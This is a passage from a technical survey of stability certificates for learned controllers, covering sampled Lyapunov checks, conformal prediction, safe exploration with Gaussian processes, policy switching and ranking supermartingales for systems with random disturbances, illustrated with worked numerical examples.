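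Averaging over states hides the same failures. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) requires V to decrease on average over the states that the policy visits, but V can rise at some states even when its average change is negative.

### What rules out the trap

A known Lipschitz constant can exclude the trap. In the example above, the rate of change of V goes from about −1 to +1 within a distance of 0.01. If the engineer knew that this rate could change by at most 3 per unit of distance, any state above 1 where V did not fall would lie in an interval at least 1/6 wide where V fell more slowly than 0.5 or not at all. That interval would cover about 2 per cent of the region, so 1,000 random samples would all miss it with a probability below one in a billion. If V falls faster than 0.5 at every sampled state above 1, the engineer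 can therefore conclude that V falls at every state above 1. In higher dimensions the interval becomes a ball, whose share of the region shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

V may even rise in places if the state keeps moving. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) considers the states with c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, where V falls faster than aV(x) except in a bad set. The paper assumes that the system has no resting point between the two levels, that V never rises as fast as ac₁, and that each connected piece of the bad set has a small enough volume.

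The proof bounds how long a trajectory can stay in the bad set. The dynamics are Lipschitz, so wherever V rises, a ball of known radius around the state lies in the bad set. As the state moves, this ball sweeps out a tube of fixed thickness, which must be short because the bad set has a small volume. The state has a minimum speed, so it leaves the bad set before V has risen much, and the decrease outside makes up for the rise. Trajectories that start slightly below level c₂ therefore end up and stay below a level slightly above c₁, which means they converge to a neighbourhood of the target. The trap violates the assumptions because the system rests at 1.005.

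Linear structure allows a stronger conclusion. Kenanian and colleagues study *switched linear systems*, x⁺ = Aᵢx, where the matrix Aᵢ can be a different member of a finite list at each step. They observe random starting states and their successors without knowing the matrices, fit a quadratic V and bound the violating set. Their proof for one step, when V is the squared length in the plane, goes as follows:

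1. Scaling a state scales its successor by the same factor, so it is enough to study states on the unit circle.
2. Suppose that all states on the circle, except a fraction ε, move to within γ of the origin. By linearity, every weighted average of these good states also moves to within γ of the origin.
3. The violating set does the most damage when it consists of two opposite arcs. Even then, the averages of the good states fill a disc of radius cos(πε/2).
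4. Scaling that disc up to the unit disc shows that every state on the circle moves to within γ/cos(πε/2) of the origin. If this number is below 1, the system is stable.

With 1,000 samples and two matrices, the engineer can be 99 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of the combinations of state and matrix violate the condition. In the worst case these involve 2 per cent of the circle, and cos(πε/2) is 0.9995. So if the good states shrink to 0.9 times their size, all states shrink to about 0.9005 times theirs or less. In the example with factor 1.001, the good states may not shrink at all in the worst case, which puts the bound just above 1, so the method does not wrongly certify that system as stable.

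The 99 per cent is the probability of drawing samples that guarantee stability for all time. As with the confidence event, the chance is taken only once, when the samples are drawn. The calculation also allows for V being chosen after seeing the data. Only a few samples, at most about as many as V has parameters, determine the best V, and the rest serve as fresh tests of it.

*Comments on "Data driven stability analysis of black-box switched linear systems"* (Berger and Wang, 2022) shows that this step applies a theorem that holds only for convex problems to a nonconvex problem, but that the conclusion still holds under a mild extra assumption. *Chance-constrained quasi-convex optimization with application to data-driven switched systems control* (Berger, Jungers and Wang, 2021) proves a similar theorem for a class of nonconvex problems and uses it to obtain tighter stability bounds.

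### Sampling whole trajectories

An engineer can also sample starting states and check V along each whole trajectory. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) does this for unknown systems in continuous time. It fits a V that falls fast enough along all n observed trajectories, and bounds the probability that V fails to fall fast enough somewhere along a new one. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to k/n, where k is the effective number of parameters in V.

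This approach detects the trap because most trajectories run into it, and V then stops falling at the required rate. Boffi and colleagues trained V on 50,000 trajectories of a simulated four-legged robot recovering from a push. Their upper estimate of the failure rate on new trajectories had a median of 1.11 per cent. The test covered 199 steps, so it does not show what happens afterwards.

The theory also requires finite trajectories, because V must satisfy the decrease condition with a fixed margin along each observed trajectory, and no fixed margin is possible as the state converges to the target.

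To extend the result to all states, Boffi and colleagues assume *incremental stability*, which means that trajectories that start close together stay close together. If the violating starting states make up a small enough fraction of the region, every starting state has a non-violating one nearby. The two trajectories stay close, so V must fall along both, except within some ball around the target. The assumption rules out the trap, where a start just below 0.995 leads to 0 and one just above it leads to 1.005.

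But the assumption of incremental stability already includes part of what the engineer wants to prove. If one of the two trajectories rests at the target, the assumption implies that any trajectory starting near the target stays near it. The number of samples also grows exponentially with the dimension. Ignoring constants, a ball of radius 0.1 requires about 10⁴ trajectories per parameter of V in two dimensions and 10¹² in six.

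### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a threshold for the next one. The engineer computes a score, such as the size of the model error, for each of n calibration samples. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If the next score comes independently from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 951st smallest score.

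The method needs no Lipschitz constant or norm bound, but its guarantee applies to one new sample, so its implications for stability depend on what a sample is.

*Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) draws individual states and scores how far each one violates the Lyapunov and safety conditions. A threshold of zero or less means that a new random state probably satisfies the conditions, but a small set of states may still violate them. The system with the trap would nearly always pass such a test with α = 0.05, because V falls at 99.875 per cent of its states.

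In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025), each sample is a whole trajectory with a random start and random disturbances. The result is that a new trajectory will probably reach its goal and avoid unsafe states within a fixed number of steps. It does not cover later steps.

*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the model error and adds the resulting threshold to the Lyapunov condition. It claims exponential stability only over a finite horizon. The failure probability applies to each run separately, so if it is 5 per cent, an engineer should allow for about five failures in 100 runs.

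The probability in that paper is also *marginal*, so it averages over both the calibration data and the new sample. An unlucky calibration set can therefore give a threshold that fails for more than a fraction α of new samples. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the threshold fails for at most a fraction α of new samples. For n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this moves the threshold from the 951st to the 998th smallest score.

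A new policy changes the distribution of the scores, so the old threshold may no longer apply. To account for this, the same paper raises the threshold by an upper bound on how much the new policy can increase a score. The engineer can then reuse the calibration data, but the result still allows failures on a fraction α of new samples.

### Two readings of δ

In the *frequentist* reading, the real system is fixed and the noise is random. If the engineer repeated the whole experiment many times on the same system, the error bound would be false in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions, on average. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove theorems of this kind. In the *Bayesian* reading, the system is random, drawn from a *prior* distribution such as a Gaussian process, and δ is the probability that the bound is false given the data.

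The difference is clearest when the measurements have no noise. With 17 exact measurements and a correct norm bound, the frequentist error bound holds with certainty, so δ is zero. Under a Gaussian process prior, the function is still random between the samples, so it has some probability of exceeding any given bound.

The two readings also treat selection differently. If the prior is correct, the posterior probability that a policy is stabilising is the same whether the engineer picked the policy at random or as the best of 1,000 on the same data, because that probability is already conditioned on the data. Conditioning does not turn pointwise intervals into joint ones, so the engineer still has to calculate the probability that the bound holds at all states simultaneously.

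Neither version of δ includes the chance that the assumption behind it is wrong. If a frequentist norm bound is too small for the machine, the error bound could be false in every repetition of the experiment, even with δ = 0.01. An engineer who is 90 per cent sure of the norm bound can therefore guarantee stability with a probability of only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, and making δ smaller cannot raise that above 90 per cent.

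## Improving the policy without leaving the certified region

A certificate covers only the states where the error bound is small compared with the decrease margin. Enlarging the certified region requires new measurements, often from states near its edge, where an untested action could push the system out of its region of attraction permanently. Earlier work certified regions for a fixed policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) introduced a method that also improves the policy while the system stays inside the region certified so far.

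### One round of the loop

The engineer supplies a Lyapunov function V, the Lipschitz constants and an initial policy π₀ that stabilises the origin from some small neighbourhood S₀. The policy can come from the prior model, since most models are accurate near the target. A Gaussian process with posterior mean μ and deviation σ then learns the real dynamics. Each round has six steps:

1. Bound V at the next state. By the transfer inequality, V(f(x, u)) is at most V̄(x, u) = V(μ(x, u)) + L_V βσ(x, u). The loop keeps the lowest upper bound found so far, so new data never raise it.
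2. Check the grid. A grid point x passes if V̄(x, π(x)) < V(x) − L_ΔV τ, where L_ΔV = L_V L_f(L_π + 1) + L_V. This is the earlier Lipschitz slack, with separate constants for the dynamics and the policy.
3. Choose the policy and the level c that give the largest sublevel set Ω_c in which every grid point passes.
4. List the safe experiments, which are the pairs (x, u) with x in Ω_c and V̄(x, u) ≤ c. The action u may raise V, provided that the next state stays in Ω_c.
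5. Drive the system to the safe pair where the gap between the upper and lower bounds on V is widest, and measure the next state.
6. Update the Gaussian process with the measurement.

If an exploration strategy proposes an action with V̄(x, u) > c, the controller applies the certified policy's action π(x) instead. Because π lowers V, this step also ends in Ω_c. The system therefore stays in Ω_c during exploration, but it need not converge until the controller follows π alone.

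### The loop on the running example

For simplicity, suppose the engineer replaces the Gaussian process with a Lipschitz bound, knowing that d has Lipschitz constant 1. The engineer also knows that the policy u = −0.7x keeps every state that starts between −1 and 1 in that interval and brings it to the origin. The engineer measures d at ±1 and finds 0. Beyond those points |d(x)| ≤ |x| − 1, which is below the margin 0.5|x| as long as |x| < 2, so the engineer certifies the interval from −1.9 to 1.9.

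Outside the initial interval, the policy only moves states inwards, so reaching the edge of the certified region requires an exploratory action. At x = 1, where d is known, u = 0.7 takes the state to exactly 1.9. At x = 1.5, d could be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, so the next state is within 0.5 of 1.8 + u. The controller may try any action between −3.2 and −0.4, and replaces any action outside this range with the policy's action, −1.05.

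If d is also 0 at ±1.9, the same calculation allows any region up to |x| < 3.8, and the region nearly doubles in each round. But suppose that d(x) = x − 1 for x > 1 and d(x) = x + 1 for x < −1. The real closed loop then has an equilibrium at 2, so no amount of data can extend the region past that point with the current policy, but a stronger policy can. If the machine allows actions of size up to 2, the policy u = −1.2x, capped at ±2, lowers V at every nonzero state with |x| < 2.5, while no permitted action lowers V at 2.5.

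### What the theorems prove

The stability theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that, in all rounds at once, every certified Ω_c lies inside its policy's real region of attraction. It applies to any statistical model with a uniform error bound, provided the Lipschitz constants are known.

The exploration theorem also assumes that the model error has a known bound on its RKHS norm, the noise is sub-Gaussian, the loop chooses from a finite list of actions, and the system can reach any safe pair the loop selects. Under these additional assumptions, every exploratory step ends in the region of attraction, and after finitely many measurements the loop has found at least as many safe pairs as an idealised baseline. The baseline starts from the same pairs and is given V at the next state to within ε wherever it can safely measure. It uses the same V, so "full exploration" means the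 largest sublevel set of that V, which may be much smaller than the true region of attraction.

The theorem guarantees this once the number of measurements n satisfies

n/(β²γ) ≥ CqL_V²(N + 1)/ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²).

Here σ is the noise level, γ the information capacity, q the number of state variables and N the number of pairs that could ever become safe. The theorem as printed divides by L_V², but its proof correctly multiplies by it, because a steeper V magnifies the model's uncertainty. The factor N allows for the worst case, in which each batch of measurements adds only one pair. With q = 2, L_V = 1, σ = ε = 0.1 and 40,000 states with ten actions each, n exceeds 100 million. The result shows that safe exploration can succeed, but n is not a useful estimate of how much data an engineer should collect.

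### The neighbourhood of the origin

This check fails near the target however fine the grid is, as the earlier grid checks do. A correct upper bound on the next value of V cannot be negative, so no state with V(x) ≤ L_ΔV τ can pass. In the running example, L_f = 2.2 and L_π = 0.7, so L_ΔV = 2.2 × 1.7 + 1 = 4.74. With τ = 0.01, the slack L_ΔV τ is about 0.047. Even if the engineer knows that d is zero at every grid point, the check passes only where 0.5|x| > 0.047, which means |x| must be above about 0.095.

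About half of this slack is avoidable. The closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x + d(x) has Lipschitz constant 1.5, which gives a slack of 0.025. The product L_f(L_π + 1) is larger because it doesn't account for the policy cancelling most of the system's growth.

Convergence to the origin thus depends on the assumed neighbourhood S₀. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the initial upper bound for each pair in S₀ to V(x) − L_ΔV τ, so that these pairs automatically pass the check. Very close to the origin this bound is negative and cannot hold, since V is never negative. In their appendix, they add S₀ to the safe set explicitly to allow for initial policies that are safe but do not meet the strict grid condition.

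A sound version of the argument takes S₀ to be a sublevel set of V that contains every state where the check fails. The decrease of V then brings each trajectory into S₀, where π₀ is assumed to stabilise the system. This assumption does not cover policies learned later, so the engineer must either keep using π₀ inside S₀ or prove that the new policy also stabilises the system there, for instance with a local quadratic certificate. Otherwise the proof shows convergence only to a residual set.

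S₀ also has to be large enough for the loop to start. In the running example, a region |x| ≤ c can grow only if the margin at its edge, 0.5c, exceeds the slack of 0.047. An engineer who trusts the initial policy only up to |x| = 0.05 could not certify a larger region on this grid.

### The pendulum experiment

Finding the best policy and the largest c together is intractable. A practical alternative is to first train the policy by gradient descent on its expected future cost, with a penalty on V̄(x, π(x)) − V(x) + L_ΔV τ, and then compute the largest sublevel set that can be certified for the trained policy. If that region is smaller than the previous one, the engineer can go back to the previous policy. The stability theorem still applies with this method, but the exploration theorem does not.

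Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, which has two state variables. The motor is too weak to keep the pendulum from falling once it leans beyond a certain angle. The prior model was linear, with too small a mass and no friction, so the initial policy applied too little torque and had only a small region of attraction. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

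After 50 data points the certified region was much larger, control performance had improved considerably, and the pendulum had never fallen. The final region also lay inside the true one, which the researchers could compute from the simulator's equations.

These outcomes were observed in tests. The stability theorem does not guarantee them, because it requires confidence bounds that hold jointly across states, and the experiment's fixed scaling factor of 2 gives confidence only at each state separately.

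### Switching between policies that share a Lyapunov function

Each update replaces the policy while the system is away from the target. Suppose that for each b > 0 there is a single γ > 0 such that every policy lowers the same V by at least γ per step wherever b ≤ V(x) ≤ c. Then V falls at every step whichever policy acts, and the earlier convergence proof holds for any order of switching.

If the policies have different certified levels c₁, c₂, …, switching to policy i is allowed only at states where V(x) ≤ cᵢ. Sublevel sets of a single V are nested, so switching back to an earlier policy with a larger region is always allowed.

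A common γ matters when the updates never stop. In the running example with d = 0, let the n-th policy be

u = −(0.2 + 1/(n + 1)²)x, so that x⁺ = (1 − 1/(n + 1)²)x.

Each of these policies alone brings every state to the origin. But if the engineer installs a new one at every step, the state is multiplied by 3/4, then 8/9, then 15/16 and so on. The product of these factors tends to 1/2, so a trajectory from 8 converges to 4. The grid check does not exclude this, because it guarantees only that V decreases at states between grid points, not by how much. Adding a fixed η > 0 to the slack prevents this, since every policy that passes then lowers V by at least η at each state the check covers.

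### Switching when the function changes too

The theory keeps V fixed, but in the pendulum experiment V was the value function, which depends on the policy. Switching between controllers can be unsafe even when each has its own certificate. The earlier example alternates between the controllers F₁(x, y) = (2y, 0) and F₂(x, y) = (0, 2x), which have Lyapunov functions V₁ = |x| + 4|y| and V₂ = 4|x| + |y|. Each controller at least halves its own function at every step. From (0, 1), the first controller moves to (2, 0), lowering V₁ from 4 to 2. At that point V₂ is 8, and the second controller lowers it to 4 by moving to (0, 4), where V₁ is 16. Each switch multiplies the value of the active function by four, which outweighs the halving in the previous step.

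One remedy is to require a minimum time between switches. If each policy multiplies its own Lyapunov function by at most ρ < 1 per step, and no function is ever more than M times another, then N steps followed by one switch multiply the value of the active function by at most Mρᴺ. The system converges if every policy acts for at least N steps, with Mρᴺ < 1. In the example, M = 4 and ρ = 0.5, so three steps are enough. Two steps are also enough, because each controller reaches the origin in two steps, but the bound doesn't prove this because Mρ² = 1.

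Another remedy is to let a policy take over only at a state inside its own certified sublevel set. Each set is forward invariant under its own policy, so the system never leaves the union of the sets, however often the controller switches. If both sets in the example have level 8, the switch at (2, 0) is allowed but the switch back at (0, 4) is not, so the second controller stays active and brings the state to the origin. The rule alone does not ensure convergence, but if the number of switches is finite, the last policy brings the state to the target. The number of switches is certain to be finite when the regions form a nested sequence and the controller only ever moves to a smaller one.

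### A critic as the Lyapunov function

A *critic* is a network that estimates the future cost of an action. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) uses the critic as a Lyapunov function even though it changes throughout training. The controller accepts a new critic only if its value at the current state and action is at least ν below the last accepted value, whichever version of the critic produced that value. If training finds no such critic, the controller uses a given stabilising policy π₀ instead.

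Accepted values cannot be negative, so the critic can succeed only finitely many times. With a starting value of 10 and ν = 0.1, it succeeds at most 99 times. After the last success, π₀ acts forever and makes the system converge.

The proof therefore needs no model, but it requires a π₀ that stabilises the real system from *every* state. The method does not predict where a learned action leads, so π₀ has to recover from wherever the system ends up. A policy that works only near the target, like the initial policy for the weak-motored pendulum, is not enough. In experiments on a simulated mobile robot, the method improved on π₀, whereas a standard learning algorithm without these constraints never reached the target.

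### Learning the certificate along with the policy

In each round, Gallieri and colleagues retrain the policy, the Lyapunov function V and a neural model of the dynamics. They then sample states to test two conditions: V must decrease wherever its value is between a lower and an upper level, and no step that starts below the lower level may end above the upper one. Together these conditions describe a residual set. If the test fails, they keep collecting data with the previous controller. They acknowledge that their sampling is flawed because it draws one random model error for a whole set of states instead of one for each state. They tested the components individually on a simulated pendulum and left the complete loop to future work.

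Mittal and colleagues obtain nested regions from a one-step predictive controller that weights V heavily. With an exact model, the new safe set contains every state from which a permitted action leads into the old set in one step, so the region cannot shrink. In practice a neural network only approximates V, and they note that their estimated region does not always grow. They tested the method on a pendulum and a simple vehicle model.

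### Planning a way back to a safe set

The exploration theorem of 2017 assumes that the system can reach the state-action pair chosen for measurement, which is doubtful when the dynamics are unknown. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler et al., 2025) removes this assumption. Its controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead. For every dynamics function that the confidence event allows, the plan must respect the constraints and end in a known safe set. For at least one of these functions, it must also pass through a state and action where the model is very uncertain.

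The real trajectory may miss that state, but the miss is informative too. If the model were accurate to within ε along the real path, the state after h steps could differ from the prediction by at most

(ε + η)(1 + L + … + Lʰ⁻¹),

where η bounds the random disturbance and L is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop. A larger difference proves that the system has passed through a state where the model was inaccurate. With L = 1.2 and h = 10 the second factor is about 26, so long plans need a very accurate model.

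With probability at least 1 − δ, the system respects its constraints at all times, exploration ends after finitely many rounds and never requires resetting the system, and the resulting policy is close to optimal over the planning horizon. The proof assumes a known RKHS norm bound. It also assumes that the safe sets never shrink, that some policy keeps them invariant under every plausible model, and that the controller can steer from any state in a safe set to any other. The proof does not establish convergence to a target, although an engineer could build the safe set from a Lyapunov function around an equilibrium. Prajapat and colleagues tested the method on simulated car racing and drone flight.

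### Constraints in place of convergence

Several recent methods certify only that the system avoids forbidden states. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the effect of model error on this kind of safety constraint. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) is closer to the 2017 method, since it puts the Gaussian process's error bounds into a Lyapunov condition and enlarges the safe set as the uncertainty falls. But its invariance condition requires only that V not increase, which allows the system to stay away from the target forever.

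In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study how far safe exploration can go. Their model assigns each state and action a set of possible next states, and a known Lipschitz constant lets data from inside the safe region rule out possibilities beyond it. They prove that the region never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain, and that the process converges to a point where neither can improve the other. Finding the best possible model is NP-hard, so their algorithm approximates it.

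The algorithm violated no constraints in tests on three simulated systems, two with two state variables and one with three. On the simplest, a cart with whole-number positions and velocities, the results depended sharply on the assumptions. The true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. The algorithm found the whole feasible region with an assumed value of 1.90, but only 1.08 per cent of it with 2.00. Halving the radius of the set of states where the model was exact at the start, from 2 to 1, reduced the share found from 100 per cent to 0.44 per cent. In both cases the smaller region was safe but too small to be useful. On a grid, a region that cannot gain at least one new pair in a round stops growing altogether.

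### Larger systems and hardware

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists the same obstacles for the whole line of work: the methods need an initial safe policy, their Lipschitz and uncertainty bounds are conservative, and Gaussian processes are hard to scale and tune in many dimensions.

When a system has four state variables, researchers often estimate its region of attraction by simulation instead of proving it. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a pendulum on a cart. A policy trained on a simplified linear model stabilised 26,583 of 80,979 sampled starting states on that model. On a more realistic model of the laboratory machine, the same policy stabilised a much smaller region than a policy trained on the realistic model. The study concentrated on the outer limits of the region and assumed that states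 near the target were also stable, because stable states surround them.

*Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy that varies how stiffly a robot arm resists being pushed off its path during a movement. The learning algorithm samples only stiffness profiles that satisfy a Lyapunov condition, so every policy it tries has a certificate. When the researchers removed this restriction in a hardware trial with an FR3 arm, the learning curve still converged, but the policy violated the condition, and the arm followed unstable trajectories and collided with its surroundings. This certificate covers the choice of stiffness, whereas the one in the 2017 loop comes from an error bound that shrinks as the system collects data.

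## Certificates for systems with random disturbances

The real system has been deterministic so far. The engineer may not know the error d(x), but it has the same value every time the system visits x. Many machines also receive random pushes that differ at every step, such as gusts of wind on a drone. With such pushes, the closed loop of the running example becomes

x⁺ = 0.5x + d(x) + w,

where w is a *disturbance* with mean zero, independent of everything that happened before.

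More data improves the estimate of d but does not reduce the random disturbance w. If d is constant, the average of 100 measurements has a tenth of the standard error of a single one, and the policy can subtract this estimate. It cannot do the same for w, because it has to choose each action before the next disturbance arrives. Suppose for now that d = 0, so the model is exact and only the noise w remains.

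### What persistent noise rules out

Consider the system x⁺ = 0.5x + w, where w is drawn independently at each step from the uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1. If a trajectory converged to a point p, then w = x⁺ − 0.5x would converge to 0.5p. Independent draws from this distribution converge with probability zero, so with probability one the state does not converge to 0 or to any other point.

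The state can still settle in a set. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is forward invariant, by the same calculation as for a model error of at most 0.1. The state keeps moving inside this interval, with a long-run standard deviation of about 0.07.

If the noise is unbounded, the state may not stay in any bounded set forever. Suppose the noise w is normal with standard deviation 0.1. From any state between −0.5 and 0.5, the probability of leaving that interval at the next step is at least 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. If the controller acts 100 times a second, the state therefore leaves within five hours on average. A larger interval lowers this probability but keeps it above zero, so the state eventually leaves every bounded set with probability 1.

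For a large enough set, this hardly matters in practice. A trajectory that starts at 0 has less than a one in 60 million chance of leaving the interval from −1 to 1 within a year. But in a theorem about infinite time, that chance counts the same as a daily failure, so a bound for a fixed number of steps may be more useful to an engineer when the noise is normally distributed.

### Almost-sure stability of a set

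An event happens *almost surely* if it has probability 1. A target set A is *almost-surely asymptotically stable*, in the sense that Lechner and colleagues use, if A is forward invariant for every possible disturbance and

P[ ‖x_t‖_A → 0 as t → ∞ ] = 1 for every starting state x₀.

*Almost sure stability of controlled degenerate diffusions*, which treats continuous time, also requires trajectories that start near the target to stay near it. It calls a closed set A stabilisable if suitable actions keep ‖x_t‖_A ≤ γ(‖x₀‖_A) for all t almost surely, where γ is increasing and γ(0) = 0.

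Cesaroni, in *A converse Lyapunov theorem for almost sure stabilizability*, shows how demanding this is. For the target 0, some action must make both the drift and the noise vanish there, and near the target the noise may push the state only along the level sets of V. For example, suppose a pull of strength b draws a point in the plane towards the origin while white noise of strength s pushes it at right angles to the pull, and both are proportional to the distance from the origin. The direction of the point is then random, but its distance changes at the deterministic relative rate s²/2 − b. The term s²/2 appears because each sideways push moves the point along a tangent to its circle around the origin, and therefore outwards. The system is stable only if b is at least s²/2.

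### Stochastic Lyapunov functions

Most certificates allow V to rise on some steps and require only that it fall on average. A *stochastic Lyapunov function* is continuous, zero on the target and positive outside it, and satisfies

E[V(x⁺)] < V(x) for every x outside A,

where the expectation is over the next disturbance.

The choice of V matters more than it did without noise. Suppose each step multiplies the state by 0.1 or by 2, with equal probability. The average of |x| grows by 5 per cent per step, so V = |x| is not a certificate. But V = √|x| is one, because it falls by 13 per cent per step on average, and the state converges to 0 almost surely. The average of |x| grows only because of rare trajectories with long runs of doublings.

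To prove convergence, let m(x) = V(x) − E[V(x⁺)] be the expected decrease. V starts at V(x₀), never becomes negative and falls by m(x_t) on average at step t, so the expected sum of the decreases m(x_t) is at most V(x₀), and the sum is finite almost surely. V(x_t) also converges almost surely to some limit ℓ by the martingale convergence theorem, which *Almost-Sure Reachability in Stochastic Multi-Mode System* (2016) uses for a similar proof. If ℓ were positive, the trajectory would eventually stay in a band around the level ℓ. As long as m has a positive minimum on each such band, the sum of the decreases would then be infinite, which is a contradiction, so ℓ = 0.

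Sublevel sets are no longer forward invariant, but there is a substitute. A nonnegative quantity that never rises on average satisfies

P[ V(x_t) ≥ λ at some time t ] ≤ V(x₀)/λ.

In the example with √|x|, a trajectory starting at x₀ = 0.0001 has V(x₀) = 0.01, so the chance that |x| ever reaches 1 is at most 1 per cent. This bound is the probabilistic form of staying near the target. If a certificate holds only on a sublevel set Ω_c, then by the same inequality the trajectory may leave Ω_c with a probability of up to V(x₀)/c, and convergence is certain only for trajectories that stay.

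### Ranking supermartingales

A *supermartingale* is a random sequence whose next value is, on average, no larger than its present one. A *ranking supermartingale* (RSM) is a continuous function V ≥ 0 for which there is an ε > 0 such that

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside A.

Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced RSMs in 2013 to prove that randomised programs terminate, and Lechner and colleagues adapted them to control.

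An RSM does not have to be zero on the target, because the argument only follows the trajectory until it enters the target. It usually cannot be zero there, because E[V(x⁺)] is nonnegative, so V(x) is at least ε outside the target and, by continuity, on its boundary. Not requiring a zero makes RSMs easier to learn. A neural network is rarely zero on a whole region, but adding a constant makes any candidate nonnegative on a compact state space and leaves every decrease unchanged. However, V(x₀)/λ is no longer small when x₀ is close to the target, so an RSM does not prove that trajectories starting there stay close.

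The fixed decrease ε also gives a bound on time, which a stochastic Lyapunov function does not. Let T be the first step at which the trajectory is in A. V falls by at least ε on average in every step before T, so if we freeze the trajectory when it enters A, the average of V after n steps is at most

V(x₀) − ε( P[T > 0] + P[T > 1] + … + P[T > n − 1] ).

This average cannot be negative, so the sum in brackets never exceeds V(x₀)/ε. As n grows, the sum tends to the expected value of T. Hence

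E[T] ≤ V(x₀)/ε,

and in particular the trajectory reaches A almost surely. If A is forward invariant, it stays there.

With V(x₀) = 10 and ε = 0.1, the expected time to reach the target set, E[T], is at most 100 steps. By Markov's inequality, the chance of needing t steps or more is at most E[T]/t, so the chance of needing 1,000 or more is at most 10 per cent.

Lechner and colleagues also derive a bound that shrinks exponentially in t. If V changes by at most c in any step, then

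P[T ≥ t] ≤ exp( εV(x₀)/(c + ε)² − tε²/(2(c + ε)²) ).

For c = 1 and the same V(x₀) and ε, this gives a bound of 3.7 per cent at 1,000 steps. At 10,000 steps the bound is less than 10⁻¹⁷, compared with 1 per cent from Markov's inequality. They state the condition as a limit c on how far the *state* moves, which is enough only if V has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

The running example with uniform noise has these numbers if V = |x| and the target is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. Outside the target, the noise is too small to change the sign of the state, so the average of |x⁺| is 0.5|x| and V falls by at least 0.1 per step on average. From x = 10, the state therefore reaches the target within 100 steps on average. It actually takes six or seven, because V falls by much more than 0.1 per step while the state is far away. A V that grows more slowly gives a better bound. For example, V =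 log₂(1 + 5|x|) starts at 5.7 and falls by at least 0.41 per step on average, so the bound drops to 14 steps.

A ranking supermartingale (RSM) exists only if the expected time to reach the target set is finite. A random walk on the whole numbers that moves up or down by 1 with equal probability reaches 0 almost surely, but the expected time is infinite, so it has no RSM.

### Verifying a decrease in expectation

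Lechner and colleagues train V as a neural network in a learner–verifier loop. The verifier uses a grid with Lipschitz slack, as for deterministic systems, but at each grid point it needs the expected value of V at the next state. This expectation has no simple formula when V is a neural network, and averaging over sampled disturbances would only estimate it.

Their verifier instead divides the range of disturbances into cells, computes an upper bound on V over each cell, and averages these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. The result is always at least the true expectation. In the running example at x = 0.3, the next state averages 0.15. Four equal cells give an upper bound of 0.175, and 100 cells give 0.151. For unbounded noise with independent components, the method first transforms each component to a uniform distribution on a bounded interval.

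The experiments used two systems with two state variables each, a linear system with limited actions and an inverted pendulum. Both were subject to bounded noise with a triangular distribution. The policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained beforehand with ordinary reinforcement learning. The starting states satisfied |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5, and the target set was |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.2. The method found and verified an RSM in 559 seconds for the linear system and 176 seconds for the pendulum.

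The theorem takes the larger diamond to be the whole state space, so no disturbance may carry the state out of it. It also assumes that no disturbance can carry the state out of the target. Lechner and colleagues consider this second assumption realistic because dynamics are typically weak near a stable point. *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems* (2022), which trains the policy together with the RSM, makes the same assumption.

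### When a disturbance can push the state out of the target

Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, object to the assumption that the state never leaves the target once inside. They argue that for an upright pendulum, this requires already having a policy that balances it, which is half the task. An RSM places no condition on V inside the target, so without the assumption the state could keep leaving and returning forever.

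Their *stabilising* RSM adds a condition inside. Suppose that the state moves by at most Δ in a step, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of V. For some positive M and η, V must satisfy

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε wherever V(x) ≥ M,

V(x) ≥ M + LΔ + η outside A.

The set S where V ≤ M lies well inside the target. From every state the trajectory reaches S almost surely, by the argument for ordinary RSMs. A step out of S ends with V at most M + LΔ, and to leave A from there, V has to climb by another η while falling on average. By the inequality for V(x₀)/λ, the probability of this is at most

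p = (M + LΔ)/(M + LΔ + η) < 1.

Ansaripour and colleagues conclude that the probability of N departures from A is at most pᴺ, so the state almost surely leaves A only finitely many times.

The last step has a gap. The number p bounds the chance of leaving A during one excursion from S, before the state returns to S. After returning it can start another excursion, and nothing limits how many there are. For example, let

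x⁺ = x − 0.1·sign(x) + w, with w uniform between −1 and 1.

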